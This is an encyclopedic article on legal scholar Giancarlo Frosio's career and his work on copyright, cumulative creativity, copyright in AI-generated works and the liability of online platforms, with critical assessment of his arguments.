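# Giancarlo Frosio: career and work on copyright, online platforms and artificial intelligence

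## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Giancarlo Frosio is an Italian-trained lawyer and legal scholar who works on copyright, online platforms and artificial intelligence. He holds the Chair in Intellectual Property and Technology Law at Queen's University Belfast and is a non-residential fellow of the Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford Law School. His CIS profile page, *Giancarlo Frosio*, listed both posts in August 2026.

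In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German music-rights society, over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. Frosio criticised the ruling within weeks in *Copyright in Formaldehyde* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, and the blog's *EU copyright law roundup* for the end of 2025 refers readers to his comment. He also edited *The Oxford Handbook of Online Intermediary Liability* (2020), an academic survey of when internet companies are liable for what their users do.

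### The legal ideas his work rests on

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their works for a limited time. It covers expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images an author chose, but not ideas. Any novelist may write about a shipwrecked sailor, but may not copy chapters from another living novelist's book about one.

Much of Frosio's work concerns the reproduction right, the owner's exclusive right to make or permit copies of all or part of a work. EU law defines this right broadly. Frosio explains in his Kluwer Copyright Blog post that it covers indirect and temporary copies, and that copying even eleven words can count as reproduction if they reflect the author's own intellectual creation. A borrowed fragment that is unrecognisable in the new work does not infringe.

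Copyright also has exceptions, which let people use a work without permission for purposes such as quotation, teaching or research. American courts apply an open-ended "fair use" test case by case, while EU law lists the permitted uses.

Whoever makes an unlawful copy is the direct infringer. A court may sometimes hold someone else responsible too, such as a person who knowingly supplied the means. Lawyers call this secondary liability, and the tests for it differ from country to country. It matters a great deal online because suing the few companies that carry, store or find the material is easier than tracing the many people who copy it. Those companies are online intermediaries, and intermediary liability is the set of rules on when they are legally responsible for what their users do.

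### Degrees and legal practice

The fullest record of Frosio's career is his own CV, from about 2023. University pages give the same main dates, but he probably wrote some of those pages too, since his profile at the Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin, switches to the first person at one point.

Frosio earned his law degree at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan in 2000. He then trained on commercial and insolvency cases at a law office in Bergamo from 2000 to 2002, and again in 2004. In 2003 he completed an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, specialising in information technology and telecommunications. He was an intern in Lecce in 2004 and 2005, where his work included e-commerce, privacy and intellectual property. His first listed article, from 2004, has an Italian title that translates roughly as "Is the machine the answer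 to the machine?" and deals with the technical locks that rights holders put on digital files.

Frosio took a second LL.M., in intellectual property, at Duke University in 2006. He stayed until 2008 as a research assistant to professors Jerome Reichman (intellectual property) and Christopher Schroeder (public policy). From March 2008 to January 2010 he practised in Milan as an associate in the intellectual property and technology group of DLA Piper, an international law firm. By his account he advised clients, drafted briefs and argued cases in court. He also published notes on decisions of the Court of Milan and a piece on the Peppermint case, which concerned file sharing, privacy and copyright enforcement.

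He had meanwhile kept up his ties with Duke, which awarded him an S.J.D. in December 2012. The S.J.D., or Doctor of Juridical Science, is a research doctorate for aspiring legal academics, unlike the J.D., with which most American lawyers qualify. According to Duke Law's *SJD Degree*, candidates must normally hold an American LL.M. They take one or two semesters of courses and pass written and oral examinations before they write a dissertation, and a faculty committee examines them on the final draft. The programme normally takes three to five years.

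Reichman supervised Frosio's dissertation. Duke Law's *Giancarlo F. Frosio* (2011), a page from his time as a candidate, lists its readers: James Boyle, David Lange, Ruth Okediji and Marco Ricolfi. Lange and Boyle had helped to establish the study of the public domain, the material that anyone may use freely. Frosio later credited a 1981 article by Lange with changing how scholars saw the public domain, and Boyle co-directed Duke's centre for the study of it. Readers at Duke were therefore likely to be sympathetic to a thesis against the growth of copyright.

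Frosio's Duke dissertation, *Cumulative Creativity: From the Oral-Formulaic Tradition to Digital Remix* (2012), had the working title "Users' Patronage". It uses the history of cumulative creativity, the making of new works by reusing, imitating and changing earlier ones, as evidence against stronger copyright. Oral-formulaic poets, with Homer as the usual example, composed from stock phrases and scenes. Duke keeps the dissertation closed to the public, but Frosio revived its working title in a 2015 article on "user patronage" and returned to its theme in a 2018 monograph.

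### The public domain and open access

Frosio left legal practice in 2010 for two posts in Turin. One was deputy director of the master's programme in intellectual property that the University of Turin runs with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. He held that post until 2013 and has taught on the programme ever since.

The other was at the Politecnico di Torino's Nexa Center for Internet and Society, which coordinated the COMMUNIA network. The European Commission funded the network from September 2007 to February 2011 to study the public domain in the digital age. EDRi's *COMMUNIA* (2007) reported 36 members from 21 countries at the start. Frosio was chief editor and main author of the network's final report, which had a delivery date of 31 March 2011. He also credited the report to months of discussion among the members. COMMUNIA (2012) posted the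 Commission-approved version online the following year.

Frosio (2011), in *COMMUNIA Final Report*, adopts a wide definition of the public domain from the COMMUNIA network's manifesto and rejects the older view that it is whatever copyright leaves over. Its core is works whose copyright has expired and information that copyright never covered. It also includes works that their owners choose to share and uses that copyright exceptions allow. On this definition, someone who lawfully quotes a new novel is drawing on the public domain. Frosio calls such a definition "a political statement, the endorsement of a cause".

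He also tried to show that the public domain has economic value. *Communia and the European Public Domain Project*, his 2012 book chapter adapted from the report, gives the example of Sigmund Freud, whose works came out of copyright in Italy in 2010. Ten publishers brought out 36 of them in the first nine months of that year, compared with 16 from 1999 to 2009. This is decent evidence that copyright expiry leads to more editions, at least for a famous author.

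His arithmetic on prices is weaker. If a book sells for €5 after expiry instead of €10, he puts the social value at €5, plus the benefit to readers who could not afford the old price. But the €5 that existing buyers save is €5 the seller no longer receives, so only the benefit to new readers is clearly a gain for society as a whole.

The report ends in fourteen recommendations, mostly addressed to the Commission. They include:

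- a shorter term of copyright, and no extension of the term for performers and sound recordings;
- full copyright only for works that their authors have registered, with moral rights alone for the rest;
- free use of digital copies of public-domain works;
- EU-wide access to orphan works, meaning works whose owners nobody can find;
- open access to all publicly funded research;
- trials of new ways to pay creators, such as a flat-rate charge for sharing culture.

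COMMUNIA also wanted lawmakers to attach an "environmental impact statement" to every intellectual property proposal, with evidence of its effects on the public domain. Boyle and others had suggested the idea.

Some of these proposals went far beyond what governments would accept. Compulsory registration, for example, would conflict with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids such formalities for foreign works. In September 2011 the EU lengthened protection for sound recordings from 50 to 70 years, the opposite of what the network had asked for. Frosio praises Europe's fixed list of exceptions because businesses can predict what it allows, but he also asks for an open-ended clause to fill the gaps. Such a clause would bring back some of the uncertainty he criticises in American fair use. The recommendations still outlasted the project, as an association that former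 members founded in 2012 used them as a basis for its campaigns.

From January to August 2013, Frosio studied open access publishing, which makes academic work free to read online, as a research fellow at the University of Nottingham. The post was for CREATe, a publicly funded British centre for research on copyright and the creative economy. Supervised by the Nottingham law professor Estelle Derclaye, Frosio (2014) wrote a 219-page review of the legal, economic and historical literature. The review identifies gaps in research on the history of open access, copyright theory, the economics of publishing, and the enforcement of rules that require researchers to publish openly.

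In February 2014 Frosio and Derclaye presented these gaps to a workshop of publishers, funders and open access advocates. According to CREATe, the participants suggested sixteen more, including the real costs behind the fees that journals charge authors. The review was meant to guide later research and did not test whether open access works better than subscriptions.

### Stanford, Leuven and Strasbourg

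In August 2013 Frosio became the resident fellow for intermediary liability at Stanford CIS. He stayed until 2016 and has been a non-resident fellow since. He started the centre's work on the subject, including the World Intermediary Liability Map, an online guide to the law in different countries, and a student group called the Stanford Intermediary Liability Lab. Platform liability became a main subject of his research at Stanford, alongside copyright.

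He also joined CopyrightX, a Harvard course with affiliated classes around the world, and launched its Turin class. According to his CV, this role ended in May 2019, but Stanford CIS still lists him as affiliate faculty.

Frosio held a postdoctoral post at KU Leuven in Belgium from September to November 2016, then moved to the University of Strasbourg. He was an associate professor at its Center for International Intellectual Property Studies (CEIPI) until December 2021 and co-directed its master's programme in European and international intellectual property law. He remained a visiting professor afterwards. In 2019 he was also chief researcher at a laboratory for information technology and intellectual property law at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow.

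At CEIPI he set up short professional courses on platforms and on AI. The first course on AI and intellectual property that he lists took place in May 2018. He estimates that the courses brought in €50,000 to €60,000 a year. He published papers on whether a machine can be an author during the same years, and co-wrote a study for the European Parliament on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works.

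The grants in Frosio's CV also date from this period:

| Year | Funder | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Région Grand Est, France | The future of copyright in the digital environment | €60,000 |
| 2019 | Higher School of Economics, Moscow | Information technology and intellectual property | €16,800 |
| 2020 | European Patent Office | AI and innovation: workshops and training | €85,700 |
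| 2020 | European Commission (Erasmus+) | Training on the risks of counterfeit goods for children | €50,000 (CEIPI's share) |
| 2020 | EU Intellectual Property Office | Dynamic blocking injunctions | €30,000 |
| 2021 | European Parliament | Cross-border enforcement of intellectual property | €35,000 |
| 2021 | EU Intellectual Property Office | Online business models that infringe intellectual property | €90,000 |

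The four projects for EU bodies come to €205,000. (The European Patent Office is a separate international organisation.) All four deal with infringement or counterfeiting. A dynamic blocking injunction, for instance, is a court order that makes internet providers block a website and keep blocking it when it moves to a new address. Frosio has often criticised heavy enforcement online, but public bodies concerned with enforcement have also hired him to study it. He has worked for the other side of the debate too. In 2020 he and his CEIPI colleague Christophe Geiger wrote a study of platform liability for Copyright for Creativity, a coalition that campaigns for more flexible copyright rules. The CV gives no fee for that study.

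### Belfast

Frosio took up the chair at Queen's University Belfast in January 2022. He designed and launched a master's programme in intellectual property law there and was its first lead. He may since have handed over that role. The Nexa Center profile still listed him as lead in March 2026, but Queen's University Belfast School of Law's *Student Newsletter Friday 28th March 2025* (2025) names Pratyush Nath Upreti as programme director, and the school is the better source on its own staff.

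He also founded the Global Intellectual Property and Technology Centre (G-IPTech), which opened on 5 June 2023 with him as director. It brings together researchers from law, technology and other fields. Its stated aims include regulation that puts the public interest first and the protection of fundamental rights, according to Irish Legal News' *QUB School of Law launches new Global Intellectual Property and Technology Centre*. The centre also holds public lectures, including one on open science and copyright.

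Frosio is writing two books, according to the Nexa Center. One is a general work on digital intellectual property law. The other, *Creativity in the Intelligence Age*, is about law, policy and market incentives.

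## Copyright, cumulative creativity and machine authorship

In his monograph *Reconciling Copyright with Cumulative Creativity* (2018), Frosio expands the argument of his Duke dissertation, that people have always made art by reusing earlier art and that modern copyright hinders this. He also published articles on the subject, including "A History of Aesthetics from Homer to Digital Mash-ups" (2015). Since 2020 he has written about whether anyone should own what an AI system produces.

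### Three models of creativity

Frosio divides the history of creativity into three "paradigms", or models of how people create. In the earliest, "harmony", which lasted from cave art to Shakespeare's time, artists worked alone or together and imitation was respectable. "Separation" followed, as the Romantic ideal of the lone, original genius took hold and copyright developed alongside it. In the model now emerging, "reconciliation", internet users again build on each other's work, in remixes, fan fiction and projects such as Wikipedia. Frosio wants the law to make room for them as well as for the individual author.

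Frosio gives much of his evidence on cumulative creativity in *Rediscovering Cumulative Creativity From the Oral Formulaic Tradition to Digital Remix* (2014), an article written as an imaginary trial. The rapper Chuck D of Public Enemy is accused of stealing a beat, and Homer and Shakespeare testify for him.

The section on Homer draws on Milman Parry, a twentieth-century classicist. Parry noticed that stock descriptions in the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, such as "swift-footed" Achilles, vary with the metre and not with the events. He concluded that generations of singers had built up a shared set of phrases, which let them compose without writing. If he was right, the poems came out of centuries of borrowing.

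Shakespeare also copied from other writers. In *The Tempest*, Gonzalo's description of an ideal state closely follows John Florio's 1603 translation of an essay by Montaigne. Frosio also cites the eighteenth-century scholar Edmond Malone, who examined about 6,000 lines of the *Henry VI* plays and judged that Shakespeare had copied 1,771 and paraphrased 2,373. That count is doubtful, and it is weaker evidence of copying than the Montaigne passage. Malone attributed two early printed plays to other writers, but many later scholars think they are faulty texts of Shakespeare's own plays.

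Frosio places the change in the eighteenth century. In 1759 the English poet Edward Young ranked original works above imitations. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Gerard then located genius in the writer's own mind, whereas earlier thinkers had considered it a gift from God. Frosio thinks this step mattered a great deal, because an author whose genius was a gift owed something to the community. Even the Romantics did not live up to the new ideal. Samuel Taylor Coleridge, a founder of English Romanticism, faced repeated accusations of plagiarism.

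This history shows that great work can appear without copyright, but not that weaker copyright would produce more of it now. Shakespeare earned his living from a theatre company, and nobody could instantly copy a performance. Copyright also expires, so under today's law a poet could still use phrases that were already centuries old.

Frosio has more direct evidence from recent decades. Chuck D told an interviewer that putting a hundred fragments into a song meant having "a hundred different people to answer to", and that Public Enemy had to change its style by 1991. Between 2004 and 2009, fans of the video game *Chrono Trigger* worked on several remakes and sequels, but its publisher, Square Enix, stopped them with legal letters. Some such projects might count as fair use, but few amateurs can risk a lawsuit to find out, so Frosio speaks of "feared uses". These cases show copyright stopping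 new work, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

### Reuse without permission

Frosio ends the book with a programme of reform. Its four parts are users' rights, access, the public domain and "inclusivity", according to Mimler (2019), in *Giancarlo Frosio, Reconciling Copyright with Cumulative Creativity*, a review in a law journal. The 2014 article gives an idea of what inclusivity could mean in practice. Frosio proposes different rules for different uses:

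- **Creative reuse.** Anyone may rework an existing work without permission, even for profit. The original author keeps the right to credit and can claim a royalty, at a rate fixed by law, on any revenue.
- **Commercial copying.** Anyone may sell plain copies without permission, but must pay the author the full market value.
- **Non-commercial copying.** Sharing copies with the public for free, as in online file sharing, still needs the author's permission.

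The odd result is that a company could sell copies of a song without asking permission, while a fan could not give them away. Frosio expects flat-rate charges or collective licences to solve this by making file sharing legal.

The usual argument for exclusive rights is that without them, fewer people would invest in new works. A novel may take years to write and cost almost nothing to copy, so a rival publisher with no writing costs to recover can undercut the author. Frosio's royalty addresses part of this concern, because authors would still earn money from reuse. But a film studio often pays for a novel because nobody else may film it, and it would have less reason to risk a large budget if every studio could. Some authors also want to refuse uses they dislike, whatever the price. Under Frosio's plan, they could insist only on credit and on a notice that someone had altered the work.

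Frosio replies that many online creators do not need a financial incentive, and that easier reuse would bring authors more royalties. This is convincing for fan fiction but much less so for feature films. He also postpones the question he most needs to answer, which is Public Enemy's problem of how to divide royalties when a new work borrows from several old ones.

Reviewers liked the book. Mimler found the reform chapter compelling. In its *Book Review* (2018), the intellectual property blog IPKat nominated the book for the blog's annual prize. Neither reviewer asked whether the historical examples are enough to support the reforms.

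### Why present law excludes machine authors

Frosio wrote about machine authorship in a chapter of the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Artificial intelligence in the audiovisual sector* (2020). He separates works that people make with a computer's help from works whose expression comes from the computer. Someone who uses software as a tool can own the result if their contribution is original, but Frosio finds three obstacles to protecting the machine's contribution.

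One obstacle to machine authorship is that machines are not legal persons. Frosio compares Saudi Arabia's decision in 2017 to give citizenship to a robot called Sophia with Caligula making his horse a senator. Companies are legal persons and can own copyright, but only in works that a human created.

One obstacle to AI authorship is that copyright law assumes a human author. The Berne Convention bases the term of copyright on the author's life. In 2018 an American appeals court held that Naruto, a macaque that had photographed itself, could not sue under the Copyright Act. Frosio thinks the same reasoning excludes AI as an author.

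The most important obstacle is originality. EU law protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects the author's personality. In 1986, the American scholar Pamela Samuelson pointed out that the US standard was low enough for a computer's output to meet. Frosio answers that how low the standard is does not matter, because a machine has no self to express. He allows that a conscious machine might be different.

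In the same year Frosio published an Italian article whose title translates roughly as "The non-existent AI author: a techno-legal thesis against protecting works generated by artificial intelligence".

### Four theories and one image

Whether lawmakers should change these rules is a further question. Frosio returned to the subject in "Four theories in search of an A(I)uthor", a chapter in the *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The four theories are probably those of William Fisher, a Harvard law professor who sorts the justifications for copyright into theories of fairness, personality, welfare and culture. Frosio cites Fisher's work elsewhere and taught on his CopyrightX course. Frosio's 2020 chapter touches on all four theories.

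Suppose someone types "a fox asleep in a library" into an image generator and receives a finished picture.

Fairness theories, which go back to John Locke, hold that people deserve to own what they work for. A user who types one line works for only seconds, so their claim is weak. The developers worked much harder, but they already own the copyright in their software, and Frosio objects to rewarding them twice. He also notes that most countries no longer grant copyright for effort alone.

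Personality theories, which draw on Kant and Hegel, treat a work as an extension of its maker's self. When a user asks an AI system for a picture of a fox, the user supplies an idea, which copyright does not cover, and the system determines the fox's pose, the light and every line. Frosio would deny the picture copyright. If the user then repainted the fox by hand, the repainting could qualify, but the rest of the picture would not.

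Welfare theories justify copyright by its benefits to society, above all the incentive to create. Hardly anyone needs decades of exclusive rights to be willing to type a prompt, but rights in the output might encourage more people to buy AI generators and publish what they make. The Beijing Internet Court reasoned this way in 2019 when it thought that users should have some protection, although it denied copyright to purely machine-made work. Frosio wants evidence that such an incentive is necessary and does more good than harm. Without it, he would leave the output free of copyright.

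In cultural theories of copyright, the merit of the law depends on the kind of culture it promotes. Others can freely reuse an AI-generated picture without copyright. If every such picture had an owner, artists might hesitate to publish for fear of infringing someone's rights, and speculators could collect rights just to sue. Frosio also worries that large amounts of standardised output would make culture less diverse. Refusing copyright would do little to prevent this, since people can post generated pictures without owning them.

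### Who might own AI output

Several scholars and governments have tried to find a suitable owner for machine-made works. Frosio examines the main proposals in his European Audiovisual Observatory chapter:

| Proposed right | Argument for it | Frosio's view |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright for the programmer | The programmer wrote the software that makes the work | The programmer already owns the software and did not choose the particular output |
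| Copyright for the user | The work exists because of the user | More sensible than rewarding the programmer, but the work is still not original |
| Copyright for the user as the machine's "employer" | American law treats employers as the authors of their staff's work | A human employee created that work, and a machine is not an employee |
| Copyright for the machine | The machine produced the expression | Lawmakers would have to make machines legal persons, which is premature |
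| A special right outside copyright | It could reward investment without requiring originality | The best of these options if lawmakers insist on an incentive |

Under a 1988 UK law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who undertakes the "arrangements necessary" for it. Frosio objects that naming a human author does not make the work original, and that it is often unclear who made the arrangements. In a 2006 case about a snooker video game, an English court named the programmer, not the player, as the author. Someone who prompts an image generator has a better claim to authorship than the player did, because the prompt determines what the picture is about.

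Frosio prefers to leave purely machine-made works in the public domain until someone proves that an incentive is needed. If lawmakers want an incentive anyway, he would give a special right to users who contributed meaningful labour. A user who only asked a machine for a sleeping fox would probably get nothing. He may since have become more sceptical of special rights, because Panetta (2026), in an Italian article, cites "Four theories" in support of serious doubts about whether such rights fit the basic principles of copyright.

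In 2020, Frosio called AI technology primitive and argued that it was too early to redesign the law around it. That argument is much weaker now. His main example was a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500, while today anyone can generate a detailed picture in seconds. His other objections, about originality and incentives, do not depend on how good the pictures are.

### Creative workers

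In 2020 Frosio expected AI to affect most creative industries substantially, but he noted that most creative workers did not yet fear for their jobs. By February 2023, when he drafted *The Artificial Creatives*, he thought AI was likely to disrupt the creative market. The chapter, published in a 2024 handbook on AI and work, suggests ways to limit the damage. He considers the decision on whether to reward AI output critical for artists, because protecting such output could devalue human authorship and put existing jobs at risk.

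Refusing copyright to AI-generated work gives human artists one advantage. A games company that wants to stop rivals from copying its characters has a reason to pay an illustrator, but a restaurant that needs a picture for its menu may not care who copies it. For that kind of work, AI remains a cheap substitute whether or not anyone owns the output, so Frosio's position on copyright can protect only some jobs.

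His planned monograph *Creativity in the Intelligence Age* had not appeared by March 2026, according to his Nexa Center profile.

### Scholars who disagree

Some scholars would extend copyright to machine-made works. Aviv Gaon, in *The Future of Copyright in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sees no good reason to exclude them. According to IPKat's *Book review* (2022), Gaon also tries to refute the main objections to legal personality for AI. Ajani, in *Contemporary Artificial Art and the Law*, likewise wants lawmakers to rethink copyright for art without human authors, and would borrow ideas from the law of robotics.

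A good argument for equal treatment is that two equally attractive pictures benefit the public equally, however people made them. Frosio can accept this and still treat the pictures differently. Exclusive rights stop other people from using a work, which is justified only if the work would not exist without those rights. A painting that took a year may meet this condition, but the picture of the fox does not.

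Zachary Cooper, a legal scholar and experimental musician, makes a more practical objection in *The AI Authorship Distraction* (2025). Cooper argues that courts cannot sensibly divide works into those made with AI and those made without it. Ordinary photo and music editing programs now include AI tools, which an artist may use to make a trivial correction or to produce an entire song. A label disclosing AI use is therefore almost uninformative. Nobody can reliably check how a work was made either, so a rule against protecting AI output rewards artists who hide their use of it. Cooper would stop looking for a threshold of human involvement wherever a work is plainly original and nobody disputes its stated author.

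Frosio's distinction can answer part of this because it depends on what the human contributed, not on whether they used AI. A musician who cleans up a recording with AI therefore keeps the copyright. *Understanding authorship in Artificial Intelligence-assisted works* (Fritz, 2025) shows how a European court might apply such a distinction. The court would identify the people involved and the type of AI system, then ask whether those people exercised enough judgement over the composition and enough control over its execution, which the user who typed one line about a fox probably did not.

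But the court would have to know that the user typed only one line. The user could claim to have drawn the picture, and the court might not be able to tell from the picture whether that was true. Frosio discusses a proposal to make claimants prove human authorship, which would help against false claims but would also hurt honest artists who kept no record of their work. Cooper is right that the distinction makes sense in principle but that courts will often be unable to apply it.

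### Does a defence of reuse rule out machine authors?

Frosio needs more than his belief in cumulative creativity to argue against protecting AI output. He defends human remixers, such as rappers, who build on old material. Image generators also produce new pictures from patterns in old ones, so borrowing alone cannot be a reason to deny their users protection.

In 2020 he relied mainly on the rule that an original work expresses its author's self. This fits badly with his book, which criticises the Romantic ideal of the individual author. The work of Homer's singers, who on his account drew nearly everything from a common stock, might not count as original under the rule either. He could reply that he was only describing existing law, but a description of how courts are likely to decide gives lawmakers no reason to keep the rule.

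Frosio's point about incentives is a better premise. Exclusive rights limit what other people can make, so anyone proposing a new right should have to show that it is necessary. An image generator produces pictures without any incentive, and its user needs very little. The argument also fits his defence of remixing, since unowned pictures leave more material for everyone to build on.

Even so, the premise supports only a narrower conclusion, that AI users should not be able to forbid reuse. Under his own 2014 plan, copyright owners could claim a royalty for creative reuse but could not forbid it. Artists would then not have to clear rights in countless machine-made works, which would remove much of the harm he expects from copyright in AI output. He would still have to explain why a user who put real effort into an AI-generated work should not receive a royalty too.

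## Liability of online platforms for what users do

Most remixes, fan films and parodies reach their audience through a platform such as YouTube. If the platform removes one, its maker rarely goes to court, so the platform's decision is usually final. Frosio studies the rules behind these decisions. He argues that lawmakers and courts are pushing platforms to police their users, and that this harms lawful speech.

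### How EU safe harbours work

A safe harbour exempts an intermediary from liability if it meets certain conditions. The EU created its first safe harbours in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, for companies that transmit data, store temporary copies to speed up delivery, or host users' material. As *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains, national law, not the directive, determined when such companies were liable. The directive exempted those that met its conditions.

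A host such as YouTube was exempt from liability for unlawful material it did not know about, as long as it removed the material promptly once it found out. Lawyers call this "notice and takedown", because the host usually learns of the material from a complaint. In *The Death of 'No Monitoring Obligations'* (2017), Frosio describes the system as based on negligence, since a host becomes liable only if it fails to act on what it knows.

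The directive also barred EU countries from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they carried or search for signs of illegality. Courts could still order a host to prevent a particular infringement, and the directive's preamble allowed monitoring "in a specific case". Much of the later argument is about how to distinguish specific duties from general ones.

Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive changed the rules for services that share large amounts of users' uploads. Laurence (2022) explains in *Directive 2019/790/EU on Copyright and Related Rights in the Digital Single Market* that such a service is itself liable for infringing uploads unless it has the owner's permission or has made "best efforts" to get a licence, keep out works that owners have identified, and stop works from returning after it has removed them. Services less than three years old with a turnover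 under €10 million have lighter duties. Article 17 also bars platforms from blocking lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies, and requires them to let users complain to a human reviewer.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation of 2022, kept the E-Commerce Directive's safe harbours and its ban on general monitoring. It added duties for platforms to explain removals and handle complaints, and for the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Palumbo (2024) describes this as a move from liability after the event to an approach that also regulates platforms in advance. The special copyright rules for content-sharing services in Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive still apply.

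### A map and a handbook

The World Intermediary Liability Map (WILMap), which Frosio launched at Stanford in July 2014, collects court decisions, statutes and proposed laws. Frosio coordinated the volunteer researchers and institutions that supplied the information, according to Stanford CIS's *The World Intermediary Liability Map (WILMap) is Online!* (2014). The map covered more than 50 jurisdictions at its launch and later almost one hundred, Frosio reported in *Internet Intermediary Liability*.

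Stanford relaunched the map in May 2018 under a new coordinator, Luiz Fernando Marrey Moncau, with better search tools and pages on topics such as copyright. Stanford Law School (2018) acknowledged that the map could not perfectly capture the world's laws. The site is still online in 2026, but its editors do not seem to keep it up to date. WILMap's *Copyright* (2018) still features the European Commission's 2016 proposal for a copyright directive, which became law in 2019. Laurence's May 2022 entry on that directive is among the most recent on the site. The map is more useful for the history of the subject than for current law.

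Frosio's *Oxford Handbook of Online Intermediary Liability* (2020) is 782 pages long. Its opening parts classify platforms and discuss the grounds for holding them liable, along with fundamental rights and ethics. Later parts compare countries, address subjects such as copyright and privacy, and examine filters, blocking orders and voluntary measures. The last part covers when a court in one country may issue orders that apply in others.

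Frosio wrote the introduction and co-wrote three other chapters. In one, he and Sunimal Mendis consider whether monitoring and filtering are a European reform or a global trend. In *Intermediary Liability and Fundamental Rights*, Geiger, Frosio and Izyumenko (2020) consider how rights to free expression, privacy, business freedom and property conflict. In *Accountability and responsibility of online intermediaries*, Frosio and Husovec (2020) point out that business decisions and political pressure, as well as liability rules, determine what platforms do.

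The handbook won the IPKat blog's Intellectual Property Law Book of the Year award for 2020, according to Peking University's page on the chapter about China. The blog's readers choose the winners by vote, as *IPKat Book of the Year Awards 2022 winners announced!* (Bosher, 2023) describes for a later year, so the award suggests that the book was popular with specialists rather than that a jury judged it the best.

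### From liability to responsibility

Frosio's 2017 article opens with a Brazilian case about a YouTube parody of a commercial for the motorcycle maker Dafra. A user had replaced the actor's voice with a similar one that mocked the company. Google, which owns YouTube, removed the video when Dafra complained, but other users kept posting it under new titles. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ordered Google to remove all the copies within 24 hours or pay 500 reais a day. Google objected that no filter could find them all. Justice Luis Felipe Salomão answered that if Google had created an "untameable monster", it alone should bear the consequences.

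Frosio found courts elsewhere making similar demands:

- **Germany.** After Rolex complained about counterfeit watches, the Federal Court of Justice required eBay to look out for further clear infringements, if this was technically possible and economically reasonable.
- **France.** A Paris court ordered Google to filter nine private photographs of Max Mosley, the former head of world motor sport, out of its image results for five years.
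- **Italy.** A Turin court told YouTube to stop users from re-uploading certain South American soap operas.
- **China.** A Beijing court expected the internet company Baidu to check the copyright status of any upload that passed a certain number of views, but did not give the number.

Governments also press platforms to act without a court order. In 2016 Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed a code of conduct on hate speech with the European Commission. The following year, the Commission urged platforms to find and remove illegal material proactively. Frosio objects that such "voluntary" measures let governments avoid the legal limits on censorship. A court can test a statute that orders the removal of a post against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the user has a much weaker claim if a company removes the post under its own terms of service.

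In *Why Keep a Dog and Bark Yourself?* (2018), Frosio calls this a shift from liability to responsibility. Liability follows from a wrong that a court can identify, whereas responsibility is a vague expectation that platforms will prevent wrongs. The title comes from a proverb about doing work that one keeps someone else to do. Here, platforms police users so that the state doesn't have to. A platform then has good reason to remove too much, since it may owe damages for keeping an unlawful video but loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful one. The legal scholar Jack Balkin calls the result "collateral censorship".

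Frosio was right about the direction of EU copyright law, but the trend was not worldwide, and "death" overstated what had happened to the monitoring ban. The Dafra order did not cover future uploads, and most of the European orders concerned particular works or images. Frosio himself reports that Argentina's Supreme Court refused to make search engines filter their results and that a Madrid court rejected an order against future infringements on YouTube. The DSA later kept the ban. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' file sharing (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

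Scholars also disagree about which orders breach the ban. Frosio accepts that a duty can be specific if it covers a narrow set of obvious infringements. Angelopoulos and Senftleben (2021), in *An Endless Odyssey?*, instead treat a duty as general whenever a platform must search everything on its service for certain content, however precisely a court defines that content. They argue that YouTube cannot find one soap opera without scanning every upload. Their reading would make the ban effectively limit filtering, but would also stop courts from ordering a platform to keep out a single pirated film.

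### One parody under two systems

Suppose someone in the EU uploads a video like the Dafra parody, and that a court would find it lawful.

Under notice and takedown, the video goes online at once. Dafra finds it and complains to YouTube. A YouTube employee can watch the video, see that it is a joke and leave it up, but removing it is safer because YouTube risks liability if a court disagrees. The uploader can object, and under the DSA YouTube must give reasons and consider the objection. Frosio admits that hosts remove too much under this system. He still prefers it because someone has to consider the particular video before it is removed, and by then people may have seen it.

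With an upload filter, Dafra gives YouTube a copy of its commercial in advance. YouTube's Content ID software turns the copy into a digital fingerprint and compares every new upload with it. The parody has a new voice but the same pictures, so the software finds a match. Without assessing whether the copying is lawful, it then applies the policy Dafra has chosen: block the video, mute it, run advertisements and pay Dafra the proceeds, or only count the views. If Dafra has chosen to block, the parody stays unavailable unless the uploader disputes the claim and wins.

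### Objections to upload filters

Frosio's main objection to filters is that a fingerprint doesn't show whether someone may use a work. That can depend on the purpose of the use, the country, and whether the copyright has expired. The EU Court of Justice gave the same reason in *Scarlet Extended* (2011) and *Netlog* (2012), when it rejected orders that would have made an internet provider and a social network filter everything their users sent or stored.

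Frosio also adopts the court's two other reasons. A permanent filter at the company's own expense would interfere with its freedom to do business, and scanning users' profiles would interfere with their privacy. The cost argument is weak for YouTube, which built Content ID on its own initiative, but stronger for small rivals, which would have to buy or build something similar.

Frosio's work on platform liability discusses AI as a tool for detecting infringement. His chapter "Algorithmic Enforcement Online" (2020) covers platforms that rely on software to police content because people cannot check everything by hand. Fingerprinting can find only copies of files that the platform already has. A machine-learning classifier learns from examples and can flag material that nobody has reported, such as a new piece of hate speech. Platforms can therefore use classifiers to enforce far more of the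 law, but the classifiers' decisions are harder to predict or explain.

In 2017 Frosio doubted that anyone could program a computer to judge fair use, though he allowed that neural networks might change this. They have, because current AI models can watch a redubbed commercial and explain the joke. A platform could therefore build a filter that spares many parodies. Frosio's other complaint still applies, because platforms and copyright owners would decide how cautious the filter should be, and users would get no hearing before it blocked their videos.

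### The case for stronger duties

Under notice and takedown, a copyright owner has to find and report every copy, and another user can post the work again minutes later. A film studio can pay people to do this all day, but an independent musician cannot. The platform is much better placed to act because it holds every file and can compare them automatically. It also earns money from the audience that the copies attract. Courts in France and Italy relied on this point, reasoning that whoever profits from an activity should bear its burdens.

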